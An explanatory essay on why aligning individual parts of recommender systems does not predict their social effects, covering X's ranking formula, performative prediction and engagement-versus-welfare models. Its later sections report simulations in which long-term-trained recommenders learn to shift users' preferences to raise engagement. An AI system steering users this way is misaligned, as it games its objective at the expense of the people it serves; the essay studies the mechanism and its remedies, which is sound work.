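# Why aligning the parts of a recommender system does not predict its effects on society

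## How a recommender system is built, and what aligning one of its parts means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items, such as posts, videos or products, that each user sees. They fill the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Recommender systems date from the mid-1990s, when a system called GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, to rate posts with a single keystroke. It predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Most people will not rate everything they read, so designers turned to recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments and viewing time, which is usually called engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, traces the change from star ratings to today's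 mixtures of these signals.

Platforms want other things too: revenue, users who come back, sometimes a healthier public debate. These goals are little help in choosing the next post for one person, because nobody can measure the long-term effect of that one choice. Engagement can be measured for every post shown. Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* therefore describes engagement as a proxy for the higher goals, and predicting it as the core of nearly every social media feed.

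Many other models surround that core. Each is a component with a local objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune it to improve. These components do jobs such as finding candidate posts, predicting replies and flagging abuse. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the quality of these components about the system's aggregate outcomes, which are its results for a whole population, such as average political hostility or the kinds of posts people write.

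### One post, from upload to screen

X is the easiest system to follow because the company has published much of its code since March 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced each decision in the 2025 version of the code back from the finished feed to its origin. It found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. On 13 August 2026 X published more, including the working weights of its ranking formula and the code that filters posts, as reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Most of the figures below come from the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code.

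Suppose a resident posts a photo of a flooded street and blames the city council. Before anyone sees the post, models label it with its language, its likely topic, and the chance that it is spam or abuse. At X, the company's large language model, Grok, now does some of this work. Bekavac and Mayer found that X uses Grok in moderation, annotation and ranking.

A second user then opens the app. Scoring every post on the platform for this user would take too long, so a retrieval step first gathers a few thousand candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a model that represents users and posts as points in the same mathematical space and picks posts close to the user. Retrieval can be rough because it only has to select posts, not rank them, but the user won't be shown any post it misses.

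For each candidate, a larger model then predicts about sixty reactions. How likely is this user to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it? For how many seconds will they look at it? The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ w_k · p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k (or a predicted amount, for viewing time), w_k is its weight, and Σ means the sum over all reactions. X describes the final score in its notes to the code as a weighted combination of the predictions. The table shows this sum for the flooded street and a photo of a dog, using three of the weights from August 2026 and invented probabilities.

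| Reaction | Weight | Flooded street | Dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| **Score** | | **0.147** | **0.083** |

The flooded street ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the dog. If X had set the reply weight at 2, the dog would lead by 0.068 to 0.057 with the same predictions. The formula multiplies the large negative weight on reports by the chance that this viewer will report the post, which is nearly always tiny. It does not count reports already made, so some users were mistaken when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

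Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the formula's probabilities from its weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, which no data can show to be correct. They also point out that because the formula is a sum, every reaction can be exchanged for any other at a fixed rate. At the August weights, one extra percentage point of reply probability adds as much to the score as ten extra percentage points of like probability.

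X often revises these judgements. Li and Gao report a reply weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026. Mick, a user who follows each release with an AI model's help, reads the weight on "not interested" as having gone from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). X also changes which reactions it counts. The 2023 formula apparently left out the time a user lingers over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, on the ground that people linger over trash they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula gives each predicted second of lingering a small positive weight.

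Several rules then adjust the sum. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. If an author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%. Another step penalizes posts that are too similar to each other.

A separate set of rules decides whether to allow each of the fifty remaining posts, cover it with a warning, or drop it. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow must pass 26 additional checks, so the resident's post about the flooded street might reach only the resident's followers. Thirty-five posts go into the feed, and the software that places advertisements may still reorder them.

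Other platforms use broadly similar systems. Facebook's 2018 formula, which the company called "meaningful social interactions", was also a weighted sum of predicted reactions, multiplied by a measure of how close the user was to the poster. According to Narayanan, who reconstructed the formula from leaked documents, a reshare at first counted 30 times as much as a like, and Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. YouTube ranks mainly by expected viewing time.

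### What it means to align one part

Component alignment means making a component's local objective match what its designers or users want from that component. It covers three kinds of work, and engineers test each differently.

The simplest is accuracy. A model that predicts replies does its job better when its predictions are closer to what people do. Engineers check this on logged data kept out of training. For example, if the model gave 1,000 showings of posts a 3% chance of a reply each, about 30 should have drawn one. Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether replies are worth having.

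Designers can also change what the system predicts, so that the proxy is closer to what users value. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to viewing time because creators had learned to win clicks with misleading thumbnails. Surveys measure what users value more directly. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they are with its recommendations. As Partnership on AI explains, a platform trains a model on the answers, predicts how everyone else would have answered, and adds the prediction to the score as another weighted term. Engineers can test such a model by comparing its predictions with the answers of people who were not in the training data. But answers are hard to collect, because people do not come to a platform to fill in surveys and stop responding when asked too many questions, and those who do respond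 differ from those who don't.

A third kind of work is penalizing content that the designers do not want, such as toxic (insulting or abusive) posts. Human raters label a sample of posts, and engineers compare a classifier's output with the labels. Suppose 100 posts in a sample of 10,000 are abusive, and the classifier flags 150 posts, 90 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of abusive posts that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is 60%, so the system also penalizes 60 harmless posts. X accepts more such errors for strangers' posts than for posts from people the user chose to follow.

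In early 2021, Facebook asked users which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models to predict their answers, and ranked posts lower in the feed if the models predicted "bad for the world". This is about as close as a platform has come to building a social goal into one part of a recommender system. Narayanan notes that Facebook still had no stated theory of what is good for the world and let users decide.

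A change that passes its own test usually goes on to an A/B test. The platform gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a control group that keeps the old one. Typical measures are clicks, time spent and the number of people who open the app on a given day. These measures can determine which version of a component is released. When Facebook tested its "bad for the world" models, it looked at how often people opened the app, and it released a weaker version than the one it had first built. Most A/B tests are short, because a company that makes many changes a year cannot wait six months for each result.

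Neither stage accounts for effects on society. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for describing systems that determine what people see. It notes that engineers often develop and evaluate each tool in isolation, and it describes linking the design of a single tool to long-term effects as the main difficulty in analysing such systems.

### Social outcomes and how researchers measure them

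Unlike a click or a flagged post, most of the outcomes people worry about exist only as averages or totals over many people, and several never appear in a platform's logs.

| Aggregate outcome | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Survey ratings of one's own political side and the other side |
| Beliefs and knowledge | Survey questions on policy, and true-or-false judgements about claims in the news |
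| Well-being | Survey questions on happiness, anxiety, loneliness or satisfaction with life |
| The mix of content people see | Logs: the share of views that goes to political, abusive or unreliable posts, or the number of different sources |
| The supply of content | Counts, over time, of what people post and in what tone |

Each measure involves choices. New posts have not yet been fact-checked, so Li and Gao classify posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, which misses false claims from credible outlets. For well-being, Partnership on AI points to a standard from the engineering body IEEE, which recommends measuring well-being before and after a product change and comparing the difference with the difference among non-users. Counting something is often easier than deciding what number is acceptable. A panel of journalists and technologists found that four outlets supplied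 85 of 100 top stories in a news feed for Des Moines, and it called for more variety but did not say how much would be enough.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points.

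Studies often report effects in standard deviations so that readers can compare an effect on a thermometer with one on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction. The standard deviation is the typical spread of an outcome among people. Suppose five people have gaps of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 points. The average gap is 50, and the five gaps differ from it by 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30 points. The squares of those differences average 400, so the standard deviation is the square root of 400, or 20. If a new feed lowers the average gap from 50 to 48, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. On a satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, a change of 0.2 points would also be 0.1 standard deviations.

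The size of an effect in standard deviations depends on how much the population varies. The same two degrees would count as 0.2 standard deviations in a population whose gaps varied half as much. An average also doesn't show how a change was distributed. A drop of two degrees could mean that everyone changed slightly or that one person in ten changed by twenty. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations isn't necessarily negligible, since a small shift across a whole electorate may matter more than a large one in a few people.

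### The claim in two forms

The claim that aligning the parts does not predict the social effects has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a component's quality provides no evidence about social effects, so someone who learned that a platform had made its reply model more accurate, or its toxicity filter more precise, would have no reason to change any forecast about polarization, beliefs or well-being. In the weak form, such improvements may provide some evidence, but not enough to predict the size of the social effect, or even its direction.

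Under either form of the claim, components can still affect society. A ranking formula could change a country's politics a great deal even if nobody could predict the change from the formula's test scores. The strong form would be refuted by a few changes that reliably moved an aggregate outcome in the direction their designers predicted. Those cases would refute the weak form only if the component's own measures also distinguished them in advance from changes that did little or backfired. Prediction is likely to be difficult because deployed models alter the behaviour they later learn from, and because parts that work well alone can interact badly.

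The opposing view is that better objectives bring better outcomes. This is intuitive. If a recommender optimizes for clicks, and clicks are a poor measure of what people value, a better measure should help. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, was an early argument for this view, written for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They also hoped the work would be good practice for aligning more capable AI.

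Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the benefit on the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time per year. If aligned recommenders made that time just 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They thought effects on the rest of users' lives would probably be larger, and mentioned social stability as a more speculative gain. They also gave about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they did not think their main argument depended on it.

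They also saw how a partly aligned system might go wrong. A filter that suppresses anger would suppress warranted anger too, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The complaint about the flooded street is a smaller example.

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray, Halevy and colleagues set out a more careful version of the programme. The group came from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, and wanted to turn values such as well-being, safety and free expression into things a platform can measure and design for. They argued that avoiding harm is not enough, because a system that has to rank items needs an account of what is good. They did not assume that the values were compatible, and they listed the causal effects of recommenders among the open problems.

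The two sides disagree about whether benefits can be added up across people. Vendrov and Nixon multiply a gain per hour by the number of hours, which is reasonable for enjoyment because one person's better evening has little effect on another's. But polarization and the supply of content depend on how people respond to one another, so improving each person's feed separately may not improve them. Stray and colleagues accept in principle that a system devoted only to the well-being of individuals may leave society worse off.

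## Theory: models that change the data they learn from

Even if users never influenced one another, a recommender system would change the behaviour it predicts. When a model predicts that someone will watch a video, the platform shows the video more prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. Tests on logged data miss this effect because they compare a new model's predictions with what people did under the old model, and people may behave differently once the new one is running.

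Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

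Long before machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change what they predict. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome depends on it continuously. Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a candidate's vote share produces an actual share of 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60% then comes true, but a forecast of 0% would have produced a share of 30%. The published forecast may therefore have decided the election, and checking its accuracy would not reveal this.

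### Stable models and optimal models

A machine-learning model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which papers write together as θ. Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this with a distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error, or loss, on data from a distribution D, then its performative risk is

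PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. Stability is judged by comparing all models on the data that the deployed model produces, whereas optimality is judged by evaluating each model on the data that it would produce if deployed.

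Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into clicks. Suppose a platform has two kinds of users, coded x = 1 and x = −1, and predicts how likely each is to click on a certain type of video:

predicted probability = 1/2 + θx

actual probability = 1/2 + sx + bθx

The signal s is the part of users' behaviour that does not depend on the model, and the feedback strength b is the amount by which a prediction moves their behaviour. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = s/(1 − b) and the optimal model has θ = s/(1 − 2b). The table gives the results for s = 0.2 and b = 0.2.

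| Model | Prediction for users with x = 1 | Their clicks after deployment | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.194 | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but its loss is lower because it pushes users' behaviour further from 50%, and an outcome with a 77% chance is easier to predict than one with a 75% chance.

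Suppose the platform is running the stable model and its engineers test the optimal model on logged data. The optimal model scores 0.194 against the stable model's 0.188, so they reject it, even though it would score 0.183 once deployed. Collecting more logs would not help, because every click in them comes from someone who was using the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

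Old data can still help engineers judge models similar to ones they have already deployed. If they know a limit on how strongly people respond to a change of model, they can calculate a limit on a similar model's loss and sometimes rule the model out without deploying it. For models unlike any they have deployed, these limits are too wide to help. An A/B test supplies some of the missing data because it deploys the new model, though only to some users.

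### When retraining settles

Platforms rarely calculate a stable model directly. They retrain: engineers fit a model to recent data, deploy it, collect the new data and fit again. In symbols, the next model θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)). Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **Strong convexity.** As the parameters move away from their best values, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. There is then one best model for any set of data, and a small change in the data cannot move it far.
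- **Smoothness.** A change in a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most L times as much.
- **Small sensitivity.** A change in the parameters changes the data by at most ε times as much. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and counts the work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

Sensitivity is small enough if εL/γ is less than 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to at most about a thousandth of its starting value.

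If two platforms have identical users and their models start a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most Lεd. The losses have curvature of at least γ, so their lowest points, which are the retrained models, are at most Lεd/γ apart. When Lε/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between the models to at most Lε/γ times its previous value. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a process has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any start.

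Perdomo and colleagues also showed that when the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is limited, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. In the example with two kinds of users, the stable model's loss is only about 2% above the minimum. So when people respond weakly to a model, tests on logged data should predict its accuracy after release fairly well.

The guarantee can fail if people respond strongly or abruptly. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. That produces outcomes of 0, so the predictions alternate forever and no stable model exists. Abrupt responses like this are common where people act on a cutoff. Feeds have cutoffs too, since a post ranked just below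 the last one on the screen loses its chance of a click.

Even then, engineers can stop the oscillation by retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. The predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and on towards 0.5. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a general result of this kind for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Common training methods such as gradient descent have this property under standard conditions. Without assuming anything about how people respond, Farina and Perdomo showed that if a platform picks at random among the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is close to stable and gets closer with more rounds.

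This is a strong reason to doubt that feedback loops must run out of control. But a stable mixture has the same limitation as a stable model, since it only has to fit the data it produces.

### Accurate predictions in the wrong order

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple model of retraining on watch time. How long people watch a video depends partly on a stable signal, which might be its quality, and partly on the platform's last prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with higher predictions. Retraining then follows the rule

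new prediction = s + b × last prediction

where s and b are again the signal and the feedback strength. Suppose a video has a signal of 10 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5, and the platform starts with a prediction of zero. People watch for 10 minutes, so the next prediction is 10. That prediction wins the video a better place, and people watch for 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 minutes. The predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and on towards 20, where they stop changing because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. In general they settle at s/(1 − b), provided that b lies between −1 and 1.

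The platform itself causes half of the 20 minutes. This does not harm the ranking if the feedback strength is the same for every video, because retraining then multiplies every signal by the same number and the best video still comes first. Hardt optimistically concludes that repeated retraining can eventually rank items by quality, even if a platform's display order determines 90% of a click and the item's quality only 10%.

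The conclusion assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video, but videos probably differ in how much they gain from prominent placement. People may search for a guide to fixing a tap wherever the platform puts it, but watch a prank clip only because it appears in front of them. Suppose the guide has a signal of 10 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while the clip has a signal of 8 and a feedback strength of 0.6.

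| Round of training | Repair guide: predicted minutes | Prank clip: predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Eventually | 12.5 | 20 |

The clip overtakes the guide in the second round and stays ahead. Once the predictions settle, both are exactly right, because people watch the guide for 12.5 minutes and the clip for 20. An engineer who checked the model on new data would find no error, but the ranking would still reverse the order of the signals. Hardt's paper gives the formula for unequal feedback, which rescales each item's signal by a different amount.

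Retraining can also make the predictions in this model grow without limit. This happens if the feedback strength b is above 1, because each extra predicted minute then adds more than one actual minute. Hardt shows that regularization, a standard penalty on large predictions, can prevent this. With a penalty of size δ, the platform divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and the predictions settle if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. When only the order of items matters, the platform can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for positive feedback of any strength, as long as the strength is the same for all items.

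With a regularization penalty of 2, the predictions settle at about 3.6 minutes for the guide and 3.3 for the clip, so the guide ranks first again. But people watch the guide for about 10.7 minutes and the clip for about 10, three times as long as predicted. This model ranks the videos by their signals but fails its accuracy test badly, while the model that passes the test ranks them in the opposite order.

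A platform could in principle correct for feedback by comparing successive models. For the video with predictions of 10, 15 and 17.5, dividing the last change by the one before (2.5/5) gives the feedback strength of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from 15 then gives the signal of 10. This works only while the predictions are still changing. At the stable point every change is zero, so the platform can no longer use the data to separate the signal from the feedback. The method also fails if people's tastes drift for other reasons between rounds, as they surely do on a real platform.

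The signal in this model is the part of watch time that does not depend on the prediction. A misleading title could contribute to it as easily as quality could, so even a correct estimate of the signal would not show that a video is good.

### Learning and steering

A platform can make its predictions more accurate in two ways. It can learn what people already do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these by comparing a new model θ with the current model φ:

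PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the brackets measures learning. It is the new model's loss on current data, which a test on logs estimates. The part in brackets measures steering, the change in loss caused by changing people's behaviour. When the platform with two kinds of users moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the loss on current data is 0.194 and steering contributes −0.011, for a total of 0.183. The platform predicts better partly because its users have become more different from each other. The click rates of the two groups would have been 40 percentage points apart without any influence from the model, but they are 50 points apart under the stable model and 53 under the optimal one.

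How much a platform can gain from steering depends on how much it can influence people. *Performative Power* (2022) proposed a measure of this:

P = the largest value, over possible changes f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over users u

Here z(u) is what user u does under the current system, z_f(u) is what the user would do if the platform made change f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. Under certain conditions, the gain from steering users cannot exceed a constant multiple of the platform's performative power P, so a platform with no performative power can gain only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a platform to a small firm that has to accept the market price, and a platform with high performative power to a firm that can set prices. In a simple economic model, personalization increases performative power and competition reduces it.

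Nobody can try every possible change, but the effect of any single change gives a lower bound on P. *Performative Power* takes such a bound from an earlier observational study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the click rate in the second slot.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on ordinary search results. They were interested in a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Because they had no access to Google's systems, they built a browser extension that rearranged results at random for each search, on the user's own screen and in about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, it recorded 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly 99% of them on Google.

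When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks on Google's original top result fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. For searches that triggered a shopping box, ranking it lower and placing adverts and boxes above it together reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with a page without either change.

The result in first place got the most clicks, whichever order people saw. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried were close to performatively stable, at least against simple reorderings that ignore who is searching. If Google had used one of the other orders, its click data would have seemed to confirm that order too. But the clicks reflected more than position, since Google's original top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

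This is good evidence that position strongly affects what people click on, but weaker evidence about recommender systems' effects on society. The researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, and each measurement covers one choice on one page. The definition of performative power allows any outcome, so P could measure polarization or well-being instead of clicks, but it would give only how far a platform could move that outcome, not the direction.

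### Systems that plan ahead

In the examples so far, steering is a by-product of fitting recent data. Steering becomes more likely if engineers train a recommender to maximize engagement over weeks or months. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta have published work on this approach. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably, so long-term training rewards recommendations that move users towards those tastes.

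Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would lead a system to exploit this opportunity. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise a system's score, and hidden if training does not lead the system to adopt that behaviour. In one of their tests, a system plays a game in which it can cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one. A system trained only for the current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

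The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a system and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The systems now often cooperated, because selection favoured copies whose earlier choices had made their current task easier. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training.

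Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender, which they scored only on how accurately it predicted clicks. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users who stayed shifted more quickly. The researchers had built both effects into the simulation by making every article shown raise interest in its topic and making users who disliked what they saw less likely to return, so the experiment is not evidence that real news feeds do this. It does show that two recommenders with the same local objective can affect their users differently because of how they were trained. Moving systems between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely fixed the problem in the simple games but did not work well in the news recommender.

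In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated media recommendation and found that a standard Q-learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed users' content preferences. They call this user tampering and argue that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in reinforcement learning do not work for it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term training. Its simulated users adjusted their tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer, and their behaviour was more predictable with some tastes than with others. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

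| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value by users' original standards. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so shortening the planning horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The recommender with a penalty did far better by the original standards, and its engagement was only 8% below that of the short-sighted one.

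Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-term training would lead to manipulation, and noted that not all real settings have this property. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence occurs in practice. These simulations are best read as proof that the mechanism can work.

It is also hard to say which changes in taste a penalty should discourage. People's tastes change anyway, and someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation may be glad of it. A system that kept everyone's preferences fixed would be undesirable. The researchers acknowledge that a random feed is a crude stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally.

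### What the theory leaves out

Performative risk measures prediction error and has no term for whether people are better off. A deployed model can even be more accurate when its use harms people than when it helps them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models that show this. One predicts which patients will soon return after discharge. If doctors give those patients extra care and they stay well, the predictions turn out to be wrong because the model helped doctors prevent those returns. The other predicts which patients will die, and its predictions turn out to be right if doctors respond by withdrawing treatment and the patients die.

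The loss a firm minimizes may also omit costs to other people. A loan default leaves both the bank and the borrower poorer, but the bank's model normally counts only the bank's loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe lending research that included the effect on borrowers and found that common fairness rules, such as requiring equal true positive rates across groups, may fail to help a disadvantaged group in the long run. They also report a result about people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, as content producers do when they adapt to a ranking. Among the performatively optimal rules a firm would choose under a broad class of assumptions about how people respond, the one that assumes everyone responds perfectly rationally burdens these people the most.

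Mathematically, the data in the distribution map D(θ) could include social outcomes, such as each user's warmth towards the other political side or a survey answer about loneliness. But someone would have to decide how much those outcomes matter compared with accuracy or revenue. Someone would also have to find out how each model changes them, and a platform's logs of clicks and viewing time do not record how people feel about their political opponents.

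## Theory: how well-behaved parts produce a different whole

A system of good parts can go wrong without any retraining. Suppose a platform has fixed models that predict every click and reply correctly. Clicks may still be a poor guide to what users want, the platform may weigh the predictions badly, or writers may change their posts to suit the ranking. Simple theoretical models show how each problem arises and when improving the parts would be enough to prevent it.

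### More engagement, less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want a refill, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the number of chips eaten. Similarly, the platform in the paper's model aims to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it sees only how long they stay.

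Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate side's preferences as the user's welfare. The user looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value (v)** is the average benefit of an item while the deliberate side is still interested.
- **Outside value (W)** is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
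- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item makes the impulsive side go on to the next one automatically.

The deliberate side is satisfied after 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then stays until an item fails to trigger the impulsive side, which adds another p/(1 − p) items. Expected session length T and welfare S are therefore

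T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user does not open the app. The table uses a value of 3, an outside value of 1 and a span of 0.8, so the deliberate side wants five items.

| Moreishness | Items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that kept raising moreishness would see engagement grow steadily until its users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if only moreishness can change, the most engaging content leaves the user with no net benefit. Better content can produce the same early growth in engagement. Raising the span to 0.9, with no moreishness, doubles the average session to 10 items and doubles welfare to 20. Raising moreishness to 0.83 instead also gives an average of 10 items, but welfare falls to 5.

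With these values, each extra item the user wants adds 2 to welfare and each unwanted item subtracts 1. A change that increases engagement therefore lowers welfare if it adds more than two unwanted items for every wanted one. If the value of items can also change, the most engaging content may differ from the best content because it is more moreish or because it has a longer span but a lower value. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

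Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose the value of an item rises from 3 towards 4 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. Welfare then peaks at a moreishness of about 0.55, when users view about six items. Engagement keeps growing until they view nearly 20, by which point their welfare has fallen back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, all values lie within 0.1 of 3, and the user's best possible session has five items. Choosing the most engaging content then reduces the user's welfare by at most about 1.2 points out of roughly 10.

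Component alignment could solve the problem even where these conditions fail. Users in this model do not affect one another, so a platform that measured each user's welfare well could optimize for that instead. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content probably has both high value and high moreishness, and the platform could help users stop.

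One way to do this is to insert breaks. Suppose moreishness is 0.9, and the platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has no value, no moreishness and no effect on how much more the user wants. By the formulas above, the average session shrinks from 14 items to about 10 and welfare rises from 1 to about 5. A platform that measured only time spent in its A/B test would reject this change.

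These losses are all measured by the deliberate side's preferences alone. If the impulsive side's enjoyment also counted, the losses would be smaller or disappear.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimize and the human goals that prediction is supposed to serve. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about the reactions. Feedback loops then reinforce these reactions, and across millions of users the result is hostility between groups and other collective harms. Lerman concludes that better prediction does not reduce the mismatch and may make it worse.

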